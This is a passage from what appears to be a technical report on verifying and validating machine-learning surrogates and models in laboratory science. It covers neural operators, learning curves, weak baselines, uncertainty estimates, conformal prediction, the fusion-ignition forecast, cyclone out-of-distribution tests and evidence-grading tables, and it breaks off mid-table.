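The glacier network is a DeepONet, one kind of neural operator. Neural operators take a whole function as input, such as the friction across a glacier, and return another function, such as the velocity. A DeepONet has two parts. The "trunk" takes a location x and returns p numbers, t₁(x) to tₚ(x), while the "branch" takes the input function and returns p coefficients. The prediction is

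velocity(x) = b₁t₁(x) + b₂t₂(x) + … + bₚtₚ(x)

The trunk therefore supplies a fixed set of patterns, and the branch sets how much of each to use. If no mixture of the patterns resembles the right answer, more training data won't help. Sharp moving fronts are especially hard to build from fixed patterns. The review *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites errors of 7.95% and 28.5% for DeepONet on two problems with such fronts, compared with 0.71% and 1.57% for a Fourier neural operator.

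Each layer of a Fourier neural operator splits its input into waves, multiplies the longest waves by learned numbers, discards the shorter ones and adds the results together. A separate local calculation restores some fine detail, and the layer then applies a simple nonlinear function. Discarding the short waves is one source of error.

A physics-informed network can be trained without any simulation runs. For the cover, it would take a depth and a time and return a temperature. Training reduces a weighted sum of four mismatches, which measure how far the network departs from the heat equation, the starting temperature, and the heat flow at each of the two faces.

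A small total can be misleading. A network that returns 20 °C everywhere, at all times, satisfies the heat equation exactly, has the right starting temperature, and lets no heat out through the inner face. It fails only at the outer face, which the fire heats. If that mismatch has a small weight in the sum, training can settle near a solution in which the cover never warms up.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a small training residual guarantees nothing about accuracy. This is slightly too strong for the heat equation, because the network's error would be small if all four mismatches were small at every point. But the training score is only a weighted average over sampled points, so the analyst still has to compare the network with an independent solution.

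### Four sources of error

The error of a network trained on simulations has roughly four parts:

total error ≈ simulation error + capacity error + data error + optimization error

The training simulations have errors of their own. The network may be too small or too rigid to represent the right answer, it may have too few examples to learn from, and training may stop at weights that are not the best available. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, use a rule of thumb for the last three parts:

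error ≈ c₁h^q + c₂N^(−β) + ε

Here h is the finest detail the network can represent, N is the number of training examples, and ε is the error left by imperfect training. The exponents q and β depend on the problem and the network. This error is relative to the simulation, so the simulation's own error adds to it.

### Learning curves that flatten

As a conventional simulation's grid gets finer, its error should fall at a known rate. The nearest equivalent for a network is a learning curve, which shows the error as the amount of training data grows. Suppose an analyst trains a surrogate for covers of various thicknesses and tests it against new runs of the same simulation. The observed rate uses the formula for the order of accuracy, with the number of runs in place of the grid spacing:

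rate = ln(E_few / E_many) / ln(N_many / N_few)

| Training runs | Typical error | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.50 °C | |
| 400 | 2.50 °C | 0.42 |
| 1,600 | 1.50 °C | 0.37 |
| 6,400 | 1.00 °C | 0.29 |
| 25,600 | 0.75 °C | 0.21 |

At the top of the table, the surrogate has too little data, and 300 extra runs reduce its error by 2 °C. Each later quadrupling of the data reduces the error by half as much as the one before, so by the same reasoning as Richardson extrapolation, the error should approach 0.5 °C. Quadrupling the data again after the last row would reduce the error by only 0.125 °C.

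The remaining half degree of error comes from the network's capacity or its optimization. If a larger network lowers that error, capacity was the limit. If retraining from new random weights gives clearly different errors, optimization is at least part of the problem.

The curve does not show the simulation's own error. If all the runs had used the three-point grid, the table would look the same, and only a grid study of the simulation would reveal the extra error of about 5 degrees.

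Error curves measured in practice also flatten as training data increases. Huang and Stuart trained a Fourier neural operator to predict pressure in porous rock. With 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples, the errors were 0.918%, 0.682%, 0.556% and 0.491%. The observed rate fell from 0.43 to 0.29 to 0.18, and extrapolating the last three errors gives a floor of about 0.42%. A much larger network trained on the same 8,000 examples reduced the error only to 0.470%. Huang and Stuart suspect that resolution or optimization now limits the error. The conventional solver could reach smaller errors with a finer mesh.

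The expected rate is hard to determine. A survey, *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025), cites a theorem that implies a rate of 0.5 for suitable architectures with enough data. In a conventional code, a rate well below the theoretical one would lead developers to look for bugs, but here the cause could also be an unsuitable architecture or poor optimization.

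The rate also depends on the inputs. On a simplified benchmark glacier, He and colleagues increased the number of training patterns from 180 to 380. Their results imply a rate of 0.4 to 0.5 for smooth friction patterns but only 0.2 to 0.3 for the roughest ones.

### Verification without a known rate

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) adapts code and solution verification to these models. Jakeman works at Sandia and the others at universities. They explain that theory gives convergence rates for some surrogates, such as Gaussian processes and polynomial expansions, but covers neural networks only in special cases. There is no general rule for how much to enlarge a network as the data grow, and optimization can stop before finding the best fit.

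They recommend measuring learning curves anyway, on simple problems with independent test data, and adding three checks:

- Train on several different samples of data. The spread in the error shows how much the result depends on which runs the analyst happened to choose.
- Retrain with different random seeds and starting weights. If four attempts have errors near 0.8 °C and a fifth has 2.1 °C, publishing only the best one would hide a serious weakness.
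- Create a network with random, known weights, use it to generate data, and check whether training can recover it.

The recovery test is the closest equivalent to a manufactured solution. A network of the same shape can represent the answer exactly, so capacity error is zero, and there is no simulation error either. Any remaining error comes from too little data, poor optimization or a bug.

Comparing predictions is usually better than comparing weights, because different weights can describe the same function. For instance, max(0, x) and 2 × max(0, x/2) are equal for every x. The test can still pass if the same faulty routine evaluates both the known network and the trained one, because the fault affects both equally.

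For solution verification, Jakeman and colleagues recommend repeating these checks on realistic problems. If a full learning curve takes too much computing, they give priority to testing the network size and amount of data that the laboratory will use. They consider it insufficient to test one trained model on one set of held-back data, which is the usual practice.

Their running example is loosely based on the Humboldt Glacier model. Code verification could use manufactured solutions, and solution verification could use the benchmark glacier, which has more realistic conditions but no exact answer. He et al. had already varied the data, the friction and the mesh on that benchmark. Refining the mesh did not reliably reduce the error. For friction of medium roughness, the relative squared error on test data fell from 2.7% to 2.0% and then rose to 2.8%, while the training time rose from about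 one hour to seven.

These checks are weaker than an order-of-accuracy test because their results can't be compared with an expected value. A laboratory can still do them now, since most of the work is retraining the model, and they would expose an unstable model. The laboratory should also look at the worst cases, since an average can hide them. Huang and Stuart's network for the air pressure on cars had an average error of 12% to 13.5%, but the error was much larger for some designs and largest for a fairly tall car.

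### Weak baselines

Whether a surrogate's error is acceptable depends partly on what a conventional solver could do in the same time. McGreivy and Hakim, of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, another Department of Energy laboratory, examined published comparisons of machine-learning and conventional methods for fluid flow and related problems in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024). They considered a comparison fair only if the methods had equal accuracy or equal running time, and if the conventional method was an efficient one for that problem.

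The cover example shows why speeds should be compared at equal accuracy. With time steps as long as stability allows, the 129-point program does about 4,000 times as much arithmetic as the nine-point one. Even the nine-point program would therefore show a speedup of thousands of times if it were measured against the 129-point program. A surrogate that is wrong by half a degree should instead be compared with the nine-point program, which is about as accurate.

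McGreivy and Hakim found 76 articles claiming that machine learning outperformed a standard method. Of these, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule for fair comparison. They also redid ten comparisons with stronger conventional methods, which outperformed machine learning in seven. The paper that introduced the Fourier neural operator reported a speedup of up to 1,000 times, but the speedup was only seven times when measured against a stronger conventional method.

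The ten papers were not a random sample; most were highly cited and dealt with simple problems. The two researchers also judged the baselines themselves, though they passed any article they were unsure about. Their search ended in April 2023 and excluded physics-informed networks, because researchers already knew that these were far slower than standard methods at ordinary simulation. The 79% figure therefore covers only part of the field up to that date, but it is a good reason to distrust claims of a large speedup until the baseline is clear.

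### Fairer comparisons since then

Several recent studies follow both rules and also count the cost of building the surrogate. The number of runs needed to recover that cost is

break-even runs = (time for data + time for training) / (conventional time per run − surrogate time per run)

Huang and colleagues timed a neural network and a conventional solver on flow through porous rock. With 1,000 training examples on a 64 × 64 grid, generating the data took about 9 seconds and training took about 245 seconds. Each run then took 0.68 milliseconds with the network, compared with 8.9 milliseconds for a conventional solve of equal accuracy. At a saving of 8.2 milliseconds per run, the network would need about 31,000 runs to recover the 254 seconds spent on data generation and training. The comparison favored the network because it ran on a GPU, while the solver ran on one processor core.

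In *Breakeven complexity*, Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026) ran both learned and conventional solvers on GPUs. The learned solvers often needed hundreds of thousands of runs to break even on simple problems, but typically only a few thousand for flow around several obstacles.

Zhang and colleagues found that surrogates break even sooner as problems get harder, while Huang and colleagues found that they take longer to break even as the grid gets finer. The results differ because the studies changed different things. Zhang and colleagues tested flow around obstacles, where a faster flow needs a finer conventional simulation. In Huang and colleagues' porous-rock test, the network's error hardly depended on its grid, so a coarse conventional solve remained accurate enough while the network became slower on finer grids. Laboratories mostly care about problems that need finer simulations, which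 is encouraging for surrogates.

Huang and Stuart did not count the computation needed to generate data and train their networks. The networks were faster than conventional solvers at low to moderate accuracy in all three tests, but the solvers were faster when high accuracy was required.

The best comparisons are clearly better than most of those in the 2024 survey. Comparisons in some papers that introduce new methods have also improved. *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (2026) coarsens the conventional solver until its error matches the neural operator's, and reports a smaller speedup than earlier work. Without a new count, these examples do not show whether the 79% has fallen. A review from October, *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026), still warns about weak baselines, and Huang and colleagues found no benchmark collection that combines strong conventional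 solvers with tests outside the training conditions.

### Errors that build up over long runs

A surrogate that moves a simulation forward in time uses each prediction as the input for the next. Suppose every step adds a new error ε and multiplies the existing error by a:

eₙ₊₁ = a eₙ + ε

If ε is 0.1%, the error after 50 steps is about 1% when a is 0.9, 5% when a is 1, and 21% when a is 1.05. The same network can therefore be accurate or inaccurate after 50 steps, depending on whether the system damps or amplifies small disturbances. The error added at each step can also grow, because the predictions gradually move away from the states in the training data, as *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* (2026) explains.

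*Fast Surrogate Modeling of Excitable and Oscillatory FitzHugh-Nagumo Dynamics* (2026) reports small errors for a machine-learning model that replaces a simulation of electrical pulses like those in nerves. After 50 steps, the error in the main variable was about 0.5%, and the only visible departure from the correct cycle was a slow shift in timing. The system returns to the same cycle after a disturbance, which probably helped keep the error small.

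Turbulence is harder for these models to predict. In *Surrogate modeling of drift-reduced Braginskii turbulence with resistivity-conditioned Koopman neural operators* (2026), a study of plasma, errors over 12 steps grew fastest in the swirling motion, and the model is suitable only for short predictions. The errors of Huang and Stuart's network for a chaotic flow grew steadily at first and then faster. Training it on two or three consecutive steps instead of one slowed the growth but did not stop it.

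A model's accuracy over one step can be a poor guide to its accuracy over a long run. *Cellular Sheaf Neural Operators for Structure-Preserving Surrogate Modeling of Constrained PDEs* (2026) compares three networks on the flow of a magnetized fluid. A U-Net, a design from image processing, had the smallest error over one step but the largest error, 90%, at the end of a long run. A network whose structure reflects the physical constraints finished with an error of 59%, and a Fourier neural operator with 63%. All three networks were too inaccurate by the end of the run to predict the details of the flow.

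Another remedy is to correct conserved quantities after each step. In one minute, the fire must raise the cover's average temperature by 15 °C. If a network predicts a rise of only 14.8 °C, the program can add 0.2 °C everywhere. Without this correction, the average would be 2 °C too low after ten minutes. The correction fixes only the average, though, so the outer face could still be too hot and the inner face too cool.

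*Benchmarking Long Roll-outs of Auto-regressive Neural Operators for the Compressible Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026) reports that such corrections for mass and momentum reduced errors in long simulations of gas flow, although the networks still reproduced fine detail poorly. *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling* (2026) describes networks that also learn how the solution responds to small changes in the inputs. This added training slowed the growth of errors but did not stop it.

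Keeping a conventional solver in the calculation is probably the safest choice for high-consequence work. Huang and colleagues judge that learned corrections inside a conventional method have the strongest evidence among hybrids. In another arrangement, the network supplies a starting guess or speeds up an iterative solver, and the solver continues until the residual of the original equations is small. A bad prediction then usually wastes time instead of changing the answer. As with any iterative solver, the program has to check that residual and not just the size of the updates, because a learned component can make the updates tiny before the residual is small.

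## Testing machine-learning models against reality

Unlike a surrogate, a network trained on measurements does not inherit a simulation's errors. But the measurements can have their own faults and gaps, which the usual test of a trained model does not reveal.

### Why a good score is not validation

Developers usually test a model on a random share of the data held out of training. Suppose a laboratory heats 1,000 insulating covers in one furnace, trains a network on 800 of the results and tests it on the other 200. The predictions match the test results to within 1 °C, but the furnace's thermometer reads 5 °C too low. The training and test data contain the same error, so the network scores well even though its predictions are about 5 °C too low.

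The score shows that the network has not simply memorized its examples, but it is not validation, because the test data are not independent of the training data. For the cover, validation would require a different thermometer and conditions closer to a real fire.

Rare events make random held-out data even less useful. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from four national laboratories, discusses models used to detect signs of nuclear weapons development. If only ten of 10,000 records show such signs and the developers randomly hold out a tenth of the records, the test set has a 35% chance of containing none of the ten.

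Anderson and colleagues also warn about leakage, which occurs when information from the test data influences the model's development. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and picks the one that does best on 100 test cases. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the chosen version will typically score about 87% by luck.

A better test holds out whole groups of data. The team could train on results from three furnaces and test on a fourth, or train on older covers and test on newer ones. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), from Sandia, recommends reviewing how developers divided their data by time and place, and using any available independent data from the place where the model will operate.

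### Gaps in the data and changes after training

Even a large data set can leave much of the input space nearly empty. If a model has ten unrelated inputs, about 65% of new cases will have at least one input in the outermost tenth of its range, where examples are scarce. Examples of unusual combinations of inputs are even scarcer.

An average score can hide this kind of gap. If one type of component makes up 2% of the stock, a classifier that gets every component of that type wrong and all the others right will still score 98%. The Sandia guidance therefore calls for separate scores for the subgroups that matter most to the intended use.

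Conditions can also change after training. If the laboratory starts using thicker covers, anyone monitoring the model's inputs can see the change. If the supplier instead changes the glue in the material so that it chars sooner, the recorded thickness and heat flow look the same but the correct temperature is different, and only new temperature measurements will show this. Anderson and colleagues recommend continuing to check a model in use, for example by watching whether its predicted probabilities change and whether they still match the outcomes.

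Developers can simulate some changes in advance. Oak Ridge added noise to signals to test two versions of a classifier, and reported that a design with built-in randomness was much more robust. At one noise level, its accuracy was 40.62%, against 25% for the standard version. But every percentage in the results is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that the test used only 32 signals. If so, the difference was 13 correct answers against eight. At a slightly lower noise level the standard version got one more answer right than the other design, so the results are weak evidence for a high-consequence use.

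### Wrong labels

Training data pair each input with a label, the answer the model should learn to give, but some labels are wrong. *Can AI get the right answer from noisy data?* (Hutterer, 2025) describes experiments at Los Alamos in which Diane Oyen's team deliberately mislabeled data and measured how inaccurate the resulting models were. Labeling errors in the tails of the data, among the most unusual examples, did more harm than errors in the middle, and a few were enough to make the model give wrong answers.

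A straight-line fit shows one reason a model can be less reliable at or beyond the edge of its data. Suppose an analyst fits a line to one temperature for each of five covers, which are 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 centimeters thick, and one temperature is 10 °C too high. If the error is in the temperature for the 2-centimeter cover, the whole line moves up by 2 °C. If it is in the temperature for the 3-centimeter cover, the line tilts and is 6 °C too high at 3 centimeters and 10 °C too high at 4. A neural network is more flexible than a line, but it also has few neighboring examples to outweigh an error at the edge.

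Random errors in the middle of a large data set tend to cancel, but Oyen points out that many errors are not random. In Hutterer's example, people might mislabel photographs of huskies as drawings slightly more often than other photographs, because huskies are fuzzy and grey. The model can learn this false connection and start identifying drawings as huskies. More data collected in the same way would only reinforce the connection.

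Oyen's team found no way to correct such mistakes automatically in a huge data set, and advises having people check the labels of examples that look unusual. This seems sensible for laboratories, where unusual cases are often the most important. The team also thinned out data sets and varied their noise to find how many examples and input features a model needs to get the right answer. Hutterer does not give the resulting numbers, which would depend on the problem.

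### How trained models state their uncertainty

A standard network returns one number, with no estimate of its error. The most common remedy is an ensemble, a set of networks trained from different starting weights or on different samples of the data. If their predictions disagree, at least one of them must be wrong.

Each network can also predict a spread for the natural variation in the result. Suppose three networks predict 103, 105 and 107 °C for a cover, each with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The total variance is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predictions:

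total variance = 9 + 2.7 = 11.7

The aleatory variance of 9 and the epistemic variance of 2.7 add up to 11.7, so the combined standard deviation is 3.4 degrees. *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2021) describes a project that separates the two kinds of uncertainty for a classifier of electrical signals from weapon components, so that the laboratory can focus on the epistemic part, which it can reduce.

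Bayesian methods start from the same idea but assign a probability to every possible set of weights, given the data, and use those probabilities to average the predictions. Exact calculation is impossible for a large network, so developers approximate it. One method that takes little computation is dropout, in which developers repeat a single network's prediction many times, switching off random units each time.

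Methods for estimating a model's uncertainty can differ a lot in practice. Anderson and colleagues compared three of them at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, using a model that sorted scientific abstracts into 60 disciplines. They tuned each method so that its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. Each method also gave a set of plausible disciplines for every abstract. The set contained the right discipline 70% of the time with the simplest method, 80% with a version that took account of related disciplines, and 83% with dropout. But dropout took 217 minutes of computing, while the other two took less than three minutes each.

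An ensemble captures only some of the possible errors. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) distinguish four causes of epistemic uncertainty: imperfect training, limited data, a model unable to represent the truth, and use outside the training conditions. Networks with the same design and data can share the last two problems and agree closely on a wrong answer. Haußmann and colleagues note that most methods are calibrated only if new cases come from the same source as the training data.

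### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's past errors into a band with a guaranteed coverage. The analyst needs a set of measured cases that played no part in training, called the calibration set. For 99 cases and 90% coverage, the steps are:

1. Run the model on all 99 cases and record the size of each error.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest. The general rule is to multiply the number of cases plus one by the coverage, here 100 × 0.9, and round up.
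4. Report each new prediction plus or minus that error.

If the 90th smallest error is 4.2 °C and the model predicts 105 °C for a new cover, the band runs from 100.8 to 109.2 °C.

To prove this, we consider where the new case's unknown error would rank among the 99 calibration errors. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, nothing distinguishes it from them, so its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. In 90 of those places, the error is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, so the band contains the true temperature. The proof does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve or that the model is good, but a bad model gets a wide band.

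The 90% guarantee holds only on average, over all new cases and all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. With any one set of 99 cases, the real coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. The band can also contain the true value for 97.5% of ordinary covers but only 60% of an unusual type that makes up a fifth of the total, which still averages 90%. A set of 99 cases can't support a claim above 99%, because at that level the band already uses the largest error in the set. A 99.9% band needs at least 999 measured cases, more than many laboratory experiments can provide.

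The conformal guarantee does not cover extrapolation, because the new case is not interchangeable with the old ones. For O'Hagan's machine, the model fitted to efforts between 0 and 4 predicted 5.65 at an effort of 10, where the actual work is 4.33. With 99 calibration cases spread evenly over the fitted range, the conformal band is about ±0.06, so the error at 10 is 22 times the band's half-width.

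Widening the band for distant inputs would again mean assuming how the error behaves where nobody has measured it.

### The forecast of fusion ignition

On December 5, 2022, the National Ignition Facility at Livermore fired 2.05 megajoules of laser energy at a target and released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. This was the first fusion experiment to reach ignition, defined here as releasing more energy than the laser delivers. A few days earlier, a team at the laboratory had told its leaders that the chance of ignition was slightly better than even.

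In these experiments, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, producing X-rays that crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel. Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues, in *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments*, explain that the outcome is hard to predict because there are few shots, the instruments measure only part of what happens, and the results vary randomly even when the design stays the same.

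The team's method combined simulations with the few relevant experiments. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, describe it as follows:

1. They ran about 30,000 simulations of the capsule, varying eight inputs. These included the timing and strength of the X-rays, the unevenness of the squeeze, and the amount of capsule material that mixes into the fuel. They then trained a neural network to imitate the simulations.
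2. They took a record shot from August 2021, which had released 1.35 megajoules, and several attempts to repeat it. For each shot, Bayes' rule gave the input values that would reproduce the measurements, such as the number of neutrons and the temperature and shape of the hot fuel. This took about a million evaluations of the model, far too many for the simulation itself.
3. They combined the results into one distribution, which described how much conditions vary between shots of the same design.
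4. The December design had a slightly thicker capsule and a more powerful laser pulse. With perhaps two weeks to make a prediction, they ran only dozens of new simulations and used them to adapt the existing network. They then fed the shot-to-shot variation through the adapted network and calculated how often the fusion energy exceeded the laser energy.

The forecast depends on the assumption that the new design would have the same kinds of imperfections as the old one. That was probably reasonable for a slightly thicker capsule, but would be harder to justify for a very different target.

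The published probabilities vary. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives 50.2% for the December shot and 17.3% for the August 2021 design. Kustowski and colleagues give 48% and 7%. By the time Spears and colleagues published the method in *Science* in 2025, the figure for the December shot had become 74%, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*. Gizmodo also reports that later changes to the model's physics raised its "accuracy" from 50% to 70%, which appears to refer to this probability. The changes may well be good physics, but the team already knew the result when it made them, so the figure of about 50% is the one to judge as a forecast.

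One success is very weak evidence about whether 50% was right. It favors 74% over 50% by a factor of only 1.5, and it favors an overconfident forecast of 100% even more. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single success rules out only true chances below 5%. The laboratory would need about 25 shots of an unchanged design to distinguish reliably between 50% and 74%. Kelli Humbird, a member of the team, told Gizmodo that the facility can make only a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year.

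The team can learn faster by checking the whole predicted range of energies and by pooling forecasts for different designs. About half of all results should fall inside the ranges to which the model assigns a 50% probability. The December result fell inside its range, near the top, but Humbird said soon after the shot that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model." Kustowski and colleagues later wrote in the slides for a talk that subsequent shots with the same laser energy "validated the predictions". In the talk's abstract, they wrote that later experiments they had predicted "begin to form a validation set", which seems closer to the truth.

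The forecast was still good work. The team recorded a probability before the experiment, so others can check it, and the probability was much higher than for any earlier design.

### A weather model that had never seen a great storm

To test whether a model can predict a kind of physics it has not seen, researchers can remove that physics from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to make longer forecasts.

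FourCastNet is usually trained on weather data from 1979 to 2015. Because stronger cyclones have lower pressure at the center, the researchers deleted every moment when the lowest air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above, along with a quarter of the data. They trained one version of the model on the remaining data and another, for comparison, on data with a quarter missing at random but all the strong storms left in. Two more versions lacked strong storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the Western Pacific, and a fifth used the full data set. They trained each version five times from different starting weights.

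The researchers then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class, with pressures below about 970 hectopascals. Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose pressure was about 960, was typical. The models trained on strong storms predicted Lee's rapid strengthening about a day late, and almost all of their 255 forecasts showed its pressure falling below 970. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first, and none showed its pressure falling below 980 during the five days.

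Across all 20 storms, these models did fairly well for about a day, until the real pressure approached the lowest in their training data. The predicted storms then nearly stopped strengthening. When a forecast started with a storm already below that pressure, the models predicted that it would weaken. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable. The model trained with data removed at random performed about as well as the one trained on all the data, so having fewer examples did not cause the failure.

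The same models predicted ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of Category 5 storms about as well as the other models did, so a developer who checked only the average score on held-out weather data would have found nothing wrong.

The models did better when the training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean. They predicted that all the tested storms there would strengthen, often to well below 970 hectopascals, though usually less accurately than the model trained on all the data. For three of 13 storms in the Western Pacific, the model trained without strong storms from that region matched the fully trained one. FourCastNet had evidently learned something about cyclones that did not depend on location.

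Training on storms outside the tropics did not help the model, although many of them have equally low pressure. In an article for a general mathematical audience, Sun and colleagues explain that low pressure is closely associated with strong wind in the tropics, but much less so at higher latitudes, where different processes drive the storms. Training on storms with similar physics in another place helped the model more than training on a different kind of storm with the same pressure.

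Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to other models, but they tested only one. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models with the main European physics-based forecast. On 41 storms from 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN forecast the storm's position better in about 90% of cases, but it still underestimated peak winds and gave miscalibrated uncertainty estimates.

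Part of the wind error may come from the labels. According to Chalumeau and colleagues, the historical data set that such models learn from underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. Oyen is concerned about this kind of non-random error in the tails. FGN's developers had trained it further on more accurate data, but its winds stayed close to those in the historical set.

Better data seem to help a great deal. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, a model also trained on a dedicated database of cyclones. It predicts tracks more than a day further ahead than the best global models, and predicts intensity better than specialized regional ones. This is consistent with the 2025 experiment, because these models have strong storms in their training data. A laboratory that wants to predict something no one has ever recorded still has no examples to train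 on, like the model in that experiment that was trained without the storms.

### How many tests a safety claim needs

If a system fails with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This is the simplest case of the binomial formula, which Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026), in *VERaiPHY*, include among the statistical foundations for testing machine learning. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, set the expression equal to 5% and take logarithms:

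n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the laboratory needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, it needs about 47,000 in total.

The tests also have to be independent and representative, which is often harder than running enough of them. Thirty thousand video frames from 100 flights are much closer to 100 tests than to 30,000, because neighboring frames are nearly identical. Tests run in simulation bound the failure rate only in the simulation. Retraining the network produces a new system, so strictly speaking, earlier tests no longer count.

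The bound also does not cover deliberate attacks. The Sandia guidance describes changes to an image that are invisible to people but cause a classifier to misclassify it with high confidence, and stickers that cause a classifier to misread a stop sign. Attackers search for inputs that cause failures, so the rarity of such inputs in random tests offers no protection.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

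Testing alone can rarely show that a model's failure rate is very low, so a laboratory can add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs at run time. The simplest detectors check whether each input falls within the range of the training data. Others measure the input's distance to the nearest training examples, or how much the predictions of an ensemble of models differ. When the detector flags an input, the program passes it to a slower or simpler system that people already trust.

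For a surrogate, the trusted system can be the original simulation. If one case in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of those but raises a false alarm on 1% of the ordinary cases, then in 100,000 runs it will catch 90 unfamiliar cases, miss ten, and send 999 ordinary ones to the simulation unnecessarily. The ten missed cases are the main concern. More than nine in ten alarms are false, but that may not matter much. If the simulation takes 1,000 times as long as the surrogate, the combination is still about 84 times as fast as running the simulation every time.

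The cyclone experiment shows how several plausible detectors can miss a serious failure:

- A check on pressure alone would have passed, because storms outside the tropics had given the models plenty of examples of low pressure.
- Forecasts that started while the storm was still weak began from familiar conditions, so even a perfect check of the starting state would have found nothing unusual.
- Disagreement within the ensemble would not have given a reliable warning for Hurricane Lee, since every forecast kept the storm far too weak.
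- Near the center of a cyclone, wind and pressure should satisfy a known physical balance. The models' forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometers of the center, but so did those of the models trained on all the data, which predicted the storms fairly well. A detector based on this balance would have raised alarms for both.

A check restricted to tropical pressure would have flagged the forecasts that started from strong storms. But whoever designed it would have needed to know in advance that low pressure means something different in the tropics.

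Checking a model's reasoning can also mislead. Anderson and colleagues describe a classifier of spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a signal. A tool that highlights the influential parts of an image sometimes showed the model relying on vertical stripes, as experts expected a good model to do. But the model had learned from ordinary photographs and was identifying the spectrograms as curtains.

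### Switching to a simpler system

Control systems need a fallback that acts in time. Suppose a network controls a furnace that must never exceed 900 °C. The furnace can heat up by at most 2 °C per second, a monitor reads the temperature once a second, and the heaters take 3 seconds to switch off. The temperature could rise by 8 °C between the last acceptable reading and the shutdown, so the monitor has to cut the power at 892 °C, or lower if the thermometer is imprecise.

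This arrangement limits the consequences of whatever the network does, so it does not need to recognize unfamiliar inputs. The monitor and the switch are simple enough that engineers can test them thoroughly and perhaps prove them correct. The laboratory then doesn't need 30,000 tests of the network to show that the furnace will not overheat. It still needs to test whether the network does its job well, because a safe controller is useless if it triggers the shutdown every hour.

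Simple fallbacks work best where a safe state exists and the system can reach it quickly. A furnace can switch off, but an aircraft can't stop in midair, so its backup has to fly and land it. The backup also has to be free of faults that would make it fail along with the main system. If the furnace's monitor and its network both depend on a thermometer that reads 50 degrees too low, the furnace will be 50 degrees over its limit before the monitor cuts the power.

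## How laboratories and regulators grade the evidence

The engineers responsible for the insulating cover could now have an order-of-accuracy test, a grid study, some furnace experiments and an estimate of how often a fire would overheat the component. Someone still has to decide whether this evidence is enough to approve the cover.

### Ranking the physics first

Sandia's procedure starts with a phenomena identification and ranking table, a tool from reactor safety. Mullins, Beghini and colleagues (2018), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, describe how to build one. Experts list the physical processes that could matter and rank the importance of each to a particular quantity of interest. They then judge whether the laboratory has good enough equations, code, validation and input parameters for each process. For the temperature of the cover's inner face after ten minutes, the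 table might look like this:

| Process | Importance | Equations | Code | Validation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat flow from the fire | High | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Conduction through the material | High | High | High | High | Medium |
| Charring | High | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Heat carried by the screws | Medium | High | High | Low | High |
| Heat lost from the inner face | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

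Charring should get funding first because it is important and the laboratory understands it poorly. Heat loss from the inner face also has low grades, but it can wait because it hardly affects the answer.

The ranking applies only to the question it was made for. In a two-minute fire, the outer face would reach about 144 °C instead of 301 °C, so charring might not matter. The ranking also depends on what the experts think of. If they don't list a seal that melts and lets hot gas in, nobody will test it, and every later check can succeed even though the cover fails.

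### Six elements and four levels

In 2007 Oberkampf and colleagues proposed the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, which divides the evidence for a simulation into six elements and grades each from 0 to 3. In shortened form, the levels are:

| Element | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Whatever is convenient | Major parts, much simplified | Most parts, few simplifications | As built, including gaps and fasteners |
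| Physics and materials | Unknown or purely fitted | Partly physical, tuned to related systems | Physical for all important processes, but with much tuning | Physical throughout, with little tuning |
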